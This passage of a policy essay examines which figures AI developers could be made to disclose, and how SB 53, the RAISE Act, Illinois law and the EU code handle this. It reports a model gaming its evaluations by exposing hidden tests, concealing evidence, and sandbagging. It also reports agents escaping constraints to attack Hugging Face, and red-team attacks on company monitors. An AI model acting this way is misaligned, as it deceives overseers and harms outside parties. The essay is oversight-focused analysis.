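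The phrase "secured by then" also matters, because OpenAI's total computing power grew so quickly. If the phrase meant about 0.2 gigawatts, the capacity OpenAI reported for the end of 2023, a fifth would be 0.04 gigawatts, or roughly 2 per cent of what the company was running two years later. The true amount would be higher if OpenAI was including chips it had ordered but not yet received. Either way, OpenAI could keep a promise that sounded like a fifth of its computing power with far less than that, so a rule would need to specify which total the share refers to and the date of that total.

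It is also unclear what a high share would mean. A company might spend more on safety because it is careful, or because its models are more dangerous and need more work. A company whose small safety team found a cheap solution would look negligent. This figure is easier to inflate than training compute and harder to interpret, and a law that rewarded a high share would mostly lead companies to relabel other work as safety work.

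A narrower requirement could still be useful. The law could list the activities that count, and require companies to report work with two purposes on a separate line and to restate old figures whenever they change the categories. Where a company has publicly promised computing power to a particular team, the law could also require it to report each year how many chip-hours that team received, since the team's members would know if the number was wrong.

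## Which figures about capabilities, behaviour, internal use and incidents could be required?

Figures on computing power describe what a developer puts into its models. A law could also require figures on what the models can do, how often they misbehave in tests, what work they do inside the company and what incidents have occurred. These relate more directly to the harms that worry legislators, but they are harder to measure because no meter or invoice records them and the developer often designs the test.

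### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability result measures how well a model performs a task that could help cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network. The figure might be the share of such tasks that the model completes. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal regulation. The plan would require developers to assess five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models acting outside human control.

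Developers want high scores on most tests, but a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities may spare them from adding safeguards, so they have little reason to push the model hard. A model may fail a hacking task because it cannot hack, or because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or used a version trained to refuse. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* notes that outsiders know too little about how companies train their models to rule this out with much confidence. A low score means very little unless the developer explains why its testing methods are good enough, as ARI would require.

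Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a more mechanical measure in November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on "perplexity", that they will not cross until they can monitor and understand AI better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. If the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

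perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, meaning that the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity is quick to calculate and leaves little room for argument over what counts as success. But it depends on the text used to measure it, including whether the model saw that text in training. It also depends on how each model divides text into tokens, so a fair comparison would need a common unit such as the character. Perplexity does not measure danger directly. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at using tools and carrying out plans without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could pose very different risks. Pachocki did not say where the initial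 limit should be.

### How a scoring rule changes the result

The best-known summary of what AI agents can do is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* warns against confusing this figure with how long the model can run.

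METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then works out how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A curve of this kind can take the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h were 10 hours and b were 1, the model would complete two thirds of 5-hour tasks and one third of 20-hour tasks.

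In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often cheated. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to expose the secret tests that would mark its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon under three rules.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
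|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The rule for counting cheating matters a great deal. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. Discarding the four leaves three successes out of six, or 50 per cent, which is the success rate that defines the time horizon.

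Each rule has some merit. Treating cheating as failure shows what the model can do by legitimate means, although a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had needed to. Treating it as success credits the model with work it did not do, but the ability to break out of a test is worth knowing about. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, although this rule seems neutral.

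METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. A law that required only "the time horizon" would let a developer choose between figures that differ by a factor of more than twenty. A better law would require the number of honest successes, cheating attempts and failures at each task length, so that readers could apply whichever scoring rule they prefer.

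### Rates of unwanted behaviour

Developers could be required to report separately how often a model cheats, deceives its users or tries to get round restrictions. Testers run the model many times and report the share of runs in which they, or a monitoring model, detect the behaviour. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

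The measured cheating rate depends heavily on the test. METR thinks the instructions around a task and its exact wording can both affect how often a model cheats. A developer might therefore halve its published rate by adding a warning to every test task, and the model would still cheat just as often for customers who left the warning out.

A fall in the rate can be a bad sign. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also saw the model reason about being in a test. METR still found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported such problems.

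A published rate would be much more useful if the developer also disclosed whether it trained the model against its chain of thought (the written reasoning that monitors read) and how well its monitors work. Such training can teach a model to hide its intentions, and METR credits OpenAI with refraining from it. To measure how well a monitor works, a tester can plant 100 violations and count how many it flags, though a capable model may hide its own violations better than the tester did. METR's *Updates* (2026) describes two related exercises. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities in both cases.

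It also matters who could have stopped publication. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What developers could disclose about internal use

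Charnock and colleagues argue that developers should make separate disclosures about their internal use of models, and they list 15 questions for developers to answer. The table below keeps their grouping of the questions and includes the benefits and risks they see in each group.

| Category | What the developer would disclose | Main benefits | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests relevant to AI research; share of internal inference; large differences in ability from public models | Shows how fast AI is advancing inside the company | Reveals research strategy; pushes rivals to speed up; repeated testing is a burden |
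| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline reviewed by a human expert, and how | Shows how much damage an accident could do | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism if people supervise little |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place; attempts to defeat them; scores on tests for misalignment and ease of monitoring | Gives outsiders grounds for confidence and lets experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers or misaligned models evade the safeguards; exposes weak practice |
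| Governance | Banned uses; rules for staff; behaviours monitored and planned responses; how the company reviews its practices; who has access | Shows whether the company could notice and handle a problem | Damages its reputation; discourages it from examining itself; lets it excuse weak rules by pointing to weaker ones elsewhere |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and sharing the details in confidence. This works well for trade secrets and for safeguards that an attacker could study, but less well for findings that would embarrass the company. As they admit, a regulator who reads a confidential report can still find the company's practices inadequate, so a company that fears this has a reason not to examine itself too closely.

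They would start with four of the questions because the answers seem valuable and easy to provide: which behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Only the last requires a number, and they see little downside for a company in disclosing it. They also suggest that a later version could track the defects reviewers find, though these data may belong in private summaries to regulators because they could reveal gaps in oversight.

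They also recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A system card comes out with a new model, so it can miss research or testing that an existing model does between releases.

In June 2025, METR had published its own list, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, which covered information relevant to visibility into frontier AI risk in general, not only internal deployment. METR later tried to gather much of this kind of information itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished facts about how the companies used them. METR could test the models directly, whereas Charnock and colleagues would rely on developers' answers about themselves, which they concede outsiders would struggle to verify.

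### Hours without steering and changes reviewed

Charnock and colleagues ask whether internal models generally work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. An average would be a poor answer because it can hide rare long runs. Suppose a company starts 1,000 tasks, of which 999 last a minute and one lasts three days. The average is just over five minutes, but the three-day run is the one in which a model could do real damage before anybody looked. A rule should require companies to report the lengths of their longest runs and the number of runs that exceed a fixed length, such as a day.

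The share of changes that a person reviews can mislead in another way, because it can stay at 100 per cent even when reviewers have much less time for each change. Suppose ten reviewers each work 40 hours a week and check all 2,000 changes to the company's code, which gives them 12 minutes per change. If AI agents then produce 20,000 changes a week and the same ten people approve them all, they have just over one minute for each.

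Charnock and colleagues partly deal with this by asking how the reviews work as well as how many there are. Tracking how many defects reviewers find would also help, though a low number could mean either that the code is good or that the reviewers hurried. Planting some known defects and checking how many the reviewers catch would show which.

### How much AI research AI does

A developer could also report how much of its research its own models do. This matters for safety because automated research could speed up the development of more dangerous models and reduce people's control over it. The companies that publish such figures measure different things.

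Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026. The figures are hard to compare because they are 19 months apart. More importantly, neither measures the share of research done by AI, because code varies in importance and researchers also choose questions, design experiments and interpret results.

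A figure that Anthropic published in September 2026 comes closer. The company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and what counts as leading is a matter of judgement. It has also reported that its staff became four times as productive on average with its Mythos Preview model. Charnock and colleagues cite that number as evidence that companies can publish summaries of this kind.

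AI could write nearly all of a company's code while speeding up its research only modestly. If a researcher spends 40 per cent of her week writing code and AI reduces that time to zero, the same work takes her 60 per cent of a week, so she can do at most 1.67 times as much. To become four times as productive, she would have to save three quarters of her working time.

Developers may also want to report different numbers to different readers, because a high degree of automation impresses investors but may alarm regulators. The safest rule would require several measures, including the share of code written by AI, the share of projects at each level of human direction and the time comparable projects take, and would define each one the same way for all developers.

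ARI would make automation the main subject of mandatory reports to the federal government, because it considers this the capability most likely to make AI development move too fast for regular reviews of safety standards. Its August plan covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would file confidential quarterly reports with metrics an auditor could check and a description of how people oversee the automated work. They would also have to report material changes within four business days. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on an ARI framework that would give the federal government more information about AI's role in developing new models. A federal task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers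 at the time.

ARI's plan is narrower than Charnock and colleagues' table but much firmer, although its four-day deadline depends on how "material change" is defined. One possible definition that Charnock and colleagues discuss is any change that undermines the developer's previous argument that its internal use is safe.

Under ARI's plan, the public would see only an annual report that combines the companies' figures. With so few companies, a combined figure could hide large differences between them. If AI did 90 per cent of the research at one of five developers and 15 per cent at each of the others, the average would be 30 per cent, and readers could not tell that one company was far ahead. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends instead that companies and industry bodies publicly share information about trends and risks in automated research.

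A yes-or-no fact or a date might be more useful than any of these percentages. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined possible legislation that includes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). To enforce the waiting period, a regulator would need to know when the model was ready and when it first worked on its successor. A company could still argue over which work counts, but it could not use an average to obscure when that work began.

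### Incidents

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, for example by breaking into a computer. Developers could report how many incidents they had each quarter, but they can only count the ones they detect.

Suppose agents at two companies each carry out a million tasks. The first company's agents break the rules 100 times and its monitors catch 90 cases, while the second's break the rules 500 times and its monitors catch 50. The second company reports fewer incidents, although its agents misbehave five times as often. A law that punished high counts would make them more misleading, because the easiest way to lower a count is to monitor less.

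OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If OpenAI had published an incident count on 19 July, it could have left out the attack in good faith. A legal reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have made OpenAI investigate sooner.

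The same attack shows that "incident" needs a definition. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. A developer could count this as one incident or 700, and would choose one if it wanted a low total. Chris Painter, METR's president, later gave evidence to the US Senate about the attack and about patterns in agent incidents across the industry. Those patterns are hard to study if each company counts incidents differently.

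A good rule would require a short record of each serious incident as well as a total. The record would include who first noticed the incident and the dates when it began and when the developer discovered it, brought the agents under control, and told the victims and the authorities. If customers or victims keep finding incidents before the developer does, its monitoring is weak, even if the total is low. Developers should also report the number of tasks their agents carried out alongside the total, since a developer with ten times the activity will probably have more incidents even if it is just as careful.

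The logs behind these records need protection too. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems had started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should guard their monitoring tools as closely as other critical security systems. ARI adds a check that does not depend on logs, which is to protect whistleblowers in law and let their reports prompt a government examination.

### Risk reports and safety cases

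The same figure can support opposite conclusions, so someone has to interpret the figures together. Developers could do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, would prefer that developers publish risk reports instead.

A risk report gathers the evidence for and against catastrophic risk at a company, now and in the near future. It would describe incidents, security failures and mistakes, record whether the company kept its commitments, and include interviews with employees about what worries them. It would also list the dangers that there is too little evidence to rule out. It need not estimate the overall risk, as long as it gives readers enough information to make their own estimate.

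Redwood Research is mainly concerned with how each document affects its writers. Researchers who have to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it. The pressure is greater because a company that could not make a good case would probably go ahead anyway. A risk report could still play down problems, but its writers are at least meant to give the strongest evidence on both sides. Redwood Research also considers current safety policies too weak and vague for compliance checks to be enough.

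Redwood Research takes seriously the objection that requiring evidence of risk, rather than proof of safety, demands too little of developers. If a developer has to prove that its model is safe and fails, the natural conclusion is that it should stop. If it only has to publish evidence of risk, and it has avoided looking for any, people may conclude that there is nothing to worry about. Redwood Research agrees that the burden of proof should fall on developers, but it expects that a focus on safety cases would mostly produce bad ones, and that pointing out their flaws would not persuade anyone to act. As a compromise, it suggests that a risk report could include a safety case along with criticism of it.

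Whether a law should require a safety case or a risk report depends on what the law lets a regulator do. If a regulator can block a model, as Amodei proposes, it makes sense to require a safety case and refuse permission when the case fails. A disclosure law does not let a regulator block a model, so a failed safety case would only be published. Evidence that other people can use is worth more under such a law, so the risk report seems the better choice.

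METR's Frontier Risk Report gives some idea of what such a document can add. Its main conclusion, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), is that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. METR reached this conclusion by studying the agents' capabilities, their alignment and the monitoring around them together, since a high capability score would not have revealed a motive and a rate of bad behaviour would not have shown whether the agents could get past the monitors.

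Full risk reports with outside reviewers would be expensive, and Redwood Research is open to delaying them until AI can make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast or do some entry-level technical jobs. The deadline for a report might therefore still depend on a number. None of the automation figures that Google and Anthropic have published would show whether AI has reached that point, because they measure shares of code, shares of projects and gains in staff productivity, not how fast algorithms improve.

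## What do laws now make developers publish?

The laws enacted by the end of 2026 require almost none of the figures on compute, test results and internal use discussed so far. They mostly make developers publish written plans and test summaries, and report incidents to officials in confidence.

Four sets of rules matter most. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, both take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of the most capable models since 2 August 2025, and a Code of Practice explains how they can comply. According to METR's comparison of the laws, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's rules on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show in another way that it complies.

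The three state laws share most of their wording. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version replaced the original text and uses California's definitions almost word for word. The table below compares the European rules, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (the amended RAISE Act), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, meaning as passed by one chamber.

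| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Generally, developers above 10^25 FLOP |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce risk; summary of training data |
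| Sent to government | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

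### What the public can read

SB 53 makes every frontier developer publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to include only its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and anything else it did to follow its safety framework, which covers the ten matters mentioned earlier.

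Of these 21 items, only the release date has to be a number. A developer can summarise the results of a risk assessment with numbers, such as the share of hacking tasks a model completed, or it can write only that the model stayed below the company's threshold. Whether the act covers a company depends on training compute, but the company does not have to publish that figure.

New York's law differs from California's by a few words that might matter. California requires a framework that "describes how" a developer "approaches" each of the ten matters, while New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A company that wrote two sentences about cybersecurity could defend them much more easily in California. Most large developers operate in both states and will probably publish one framework for both, so New York's wording may set the standard in practice.

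Illinois also requires the summaries in a transparency report to be machine-readable, so that others can check a developer's claims about its model more easily. This would help a great deal if the summaries consisted of figures, because a researcher could load every developer's results into one table, but it helps much less with prose. A bigger difference, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is that Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

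The European rules require developers to tell officials more than the state laws do, but to publish less. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report before putting one of the most capable models on the European market. The report describes the model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards, and explains why the remaining risks are acceptable. According to METR's account of the code, the developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as" publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. A developer could reasonably argue that publication is rarely necessary when regulators have the whole report.

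The AI Act also requires developers to record a model's training compute and its known or estimated energy use, and to give these figures to the AI Office on request. Developers do not have to publish them, and the state laws leave out figures of this kind.

### Redactions and revisions

All three state laws allow a developer to redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. No official has to approve the redactions in advance. A developer that considered its test scores a trade secret could therefore remove them and explain in one line that they were commercially sensitive. That line would still at least tell readers that the scores exist.

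The auditor in Illinois sees everything unredacted, but the engrossed bill gives the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General the report "with redactions", even when they ask for it. If the final act does the same, the officials who enforce the law could know less about a developer's compliance than the auditor the developer pays.

A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. This should make it harder for developers to drop a promise unnoticed, as they could when the frameworks were voluntary. But the law sets no standard for the justification, so a developer could justify weaker thresholds by citing rivals' weaker ones.

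### Summaries of training data

A separate Californian law, AB 2013, requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system released in 2022 or later to post documentation about its training data. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the legislature's summary of existing law in SB 53. AB 2013 applies to far more companies than SB 53 because it has no compute or revenue threshold.

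AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the number of data points in their training datasets, but they may give it as a general range. The EU also requires a public summary of training data, and the European Commission's template for it sets wide ranges in advance. Developers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold difference. A start-up and a large laboratory could both truthfully tick that box, and readers would learn almost nothing about how much text either had used.

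These summaries mainly help copyright holders and people worried about their personal data. They contain little information about catastrophic risk, though a fuller version could show whether a developer had removed dangerous biological research from the training data or left in questions from safety tests.

### What only governments receive

Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. In New York, the regulator must agree to any alternative schedule, and its current guidance sets the usual deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends, according to the National Law Review.

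An earlier version of SB 53 required developers to publish these assessments, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September 2025. The final version, which the governor signed on 29 September, makes the assessments confidential and exempts them from public records requests. As a result, outsiders cannot tell how thorough the summaries are, or whether two companies assess the same risks.

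The state laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. An incident qualifies if someone died or was injured because a developer lost control of a model or somebody gained access to its weights, or if a catastrophic risk led to actual harm. The only other qualifying incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception.

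This definition may not cover the attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026. An intrusion that injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage counts as an incident only if the model deceived its developer. OpenAI could argue that its agents attacked another company but did not deceive OpenAI. A regulator could reply that agents which secretly escape a restricted environment are deceiving whoever restricted them. Both readings seem arguable, and it is odd for a law about dangerous AI to leave doubt about whether hundreds of agents breaking into another company is an incident. The European code leaves less room for this argument because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to property without requiring 50 casualties or a billion dollars in losses.

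If the attack did count, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 4 August, because OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. A 72-hour deadline like those in New York and Illinois would have fallen on 23 July. A group of state attorneys general acted without waiting for a formal report. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, they told the company that it might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. They quoted reports that one agent had left notes explaining how others could escape OpenAI's constraints, that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from evaluations. They described these facts as already in the public record, but some had come from insiders talking about OpenAI's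 practices, and SB 53 would not have required the company to publish any of them.

California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents from 2027, New York's regulator from 2028 and Illinois's from 2029. All three will combine and anonymise the information, so a reader may learn that there were four incidents in a year, but not that the same company had all four.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

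SB 53 faced an early test in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law and its own framework by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards (Fortune, 2026). The framework requires special safeguards for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as high risk.

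OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had tried to clarify that the extra safeguards are needed only when high cyber risk occurs together with long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for a long time.

If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI's good faith may not help it much. SB 53 excuses false or misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that excuse does not extend to a failure to follow the framework itself. If OpenAI's reading is right, it did nothing wrong, although its safety report arguably narrowed a public commitment just when it would have applied. That could be called a material change to the framework, which OpenAI would have had to publish as such and justify. OpenAI would presumably answer that it was explaining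 what the words had always meant.

The complaint does show that disclosure can work. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published framework with a published safety report and found an apparent gap, which OpenAI had to explain in public. The comparison was possible because the framework was fairly specific. If OpenAI had promised only to apply "appropriate safeguards" to risky models, the Midas Project would have had no basis for a complaint.

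### Who enforces the laws, and with what

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois has the same rule. Private individuals cannot sue under New York's act either. The Midas Project can therefore complain about OpenAI but cannot sue it under these laws.

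The penalty clauses in the California and New York laws cover only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report incidents, but these clauses set no fine if it does not. This gap probably affects few companies today, because most that can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP have revenue well above $500 million. It could matter for a well-funded start-up with no product yet.

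California's fines are very small for the large developers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. The state's maximum penalty of $1 million would pay for roughly half an hour of that. SB 53 originally set the maximum at $10 million, before the legislature revised the bill, and even that would have paid for only about five hours. The EU's maximum is much higher, at 3 per cent of turnover, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. California's fines can add up if a company commits many violations, and a lawsuit brings bad publicity and legal costs. But a fine of this size would not deter a developer from withholding a figure it considers commercially valuable.

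New York is building a larger enforcement staff than one might expect from the size of its fines. Its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will administer the RAISE Act within the state's financial regulator. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, and that the first employee is Mark Gilman, former chief lawyer of a company that sells compliance software. A new centre at Binghamton University will give DIGIT expert help in reviewing the frameworks. The Paypers reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital.

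To register through the state's new online portal, large developers must give their names, addresses and contacts and, if privately owned, list everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for filing false information. A state spokesperson would not tell reporters how enforcement would work for a company that did not register. The act also requires the filing to contain "all the information required by the office", which might let DIGIT ask for actual figures, such as training compute, without a new law. A developer could object that the legislature meant only the sort of details it listed.

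On 17 November the New York Attorney General announced a unit called ASSET to enforce the RAISE Act and other laws on AI. The unit, which was still hiring lawyers at the time, appears to be the country's first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Two months earlier the Attorney General had asked workers at AI companies to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential website, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* describes.

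State attorneys general who sue AI companies have so far mostly used general consumer-protection law. They may continue to do so, because a consumer-protection case can be brought against a company of any size and does not require an incident to fit the narrow definitions in SB 53. The disclosure laws could still help such cases by requiring companies to publish promises that they can later be accused of breaking.

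### Is this enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 would let a company comply by stating that it does almost nothing. The bill's text largely supports this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. For example, a company could meet the requirement on outside evaluators by writing that it does not use any.

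The legislature seems to have wanted more than this. It wrote in the act's opening section that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The reporting is mandatory, but it is hard to call it standardised when there is no standard format, no common tests and no required figures. The act came out of bargaining after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. To satisfy opponents of SB 53, the legislature dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

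SB 53 allows a company to publish a long framework that has a heading for each of the ten matters, is full of words such as "robust" and "as appropriate", and commits the company to very little. This is more likely than a company openly writing that it does nothing, and much harder for a reader to spot. An open admission, which the law also allows, would in some ways be easier to deal with, because legislators and customers could read it and react.

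People who prefer light rules argue that tests for AI go out of date quickly, so a law that named a particular test could leave companies reporting a useless figure for years. They also say that detailed reports take time from the people who do the safety work, and that a rule that costs a large company almost nothing can be a serious burden for a small one, which gives the large company an advantage. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, has proposed a short "Model Facts" disclosure instead of longer reports.

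If AI models had a label like the nutrition facts on food, every developer would report the same things in the same place. Nutrition labels work as well as they do because they consist of numbers with fixed definitions, such as grams of saturated fat per serving. SB 53's seven basic items already resemble a short label for models, but a reader who knew all seven would still not know whether the model could help somebody attack a power station. A short form could be very useful if it included even three or four well-defined safety figures.

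Ziosi and colleagues defend the Californian approach, which they call "trust but verify", as a first step that will produce evidence for later policy. They think California still has choices to make as it puts the law into practice, including how much detail a framework needs, and that it will need to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents. Three of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives the reports, although people with this expertise have few other places to work.

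Their argument for requiring reports before setting standards is persuasive, because a state that had never received a risk report would have struggled to write a good standard for one. The argument is weaker on verification, since the legislature removed the audits that would have provided much of it. If California never adds standards or audits, it will have carried out the "trust" part of the policy but not the "verify" part.

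### Compelled speech and trade secrets

A legislature that wanted to make developers publish more figures would have to consider the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts give governments more leeway to require commercial disclosures. In *Zauderer* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not too burdensome.

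Numbers are more clearly factual than narratives. The amount of compute used in a training run is a fact, even if people argue about how to count it, while whether a risk is "acceptable" is an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with X Corp., the social media company, against a California law that made platforms report how they defined and dealt with categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law forced companies to take positions on controversial subjects. A developer could make the same argument against SB 53, which requires developers to explain how they define dangerous capabilities. The argument looks weaker here because there is little political controversy over whether helping to build a nerve agent is bad. It would be stronger against a state law that made developers describe their own models as dangerous or report on political bias.

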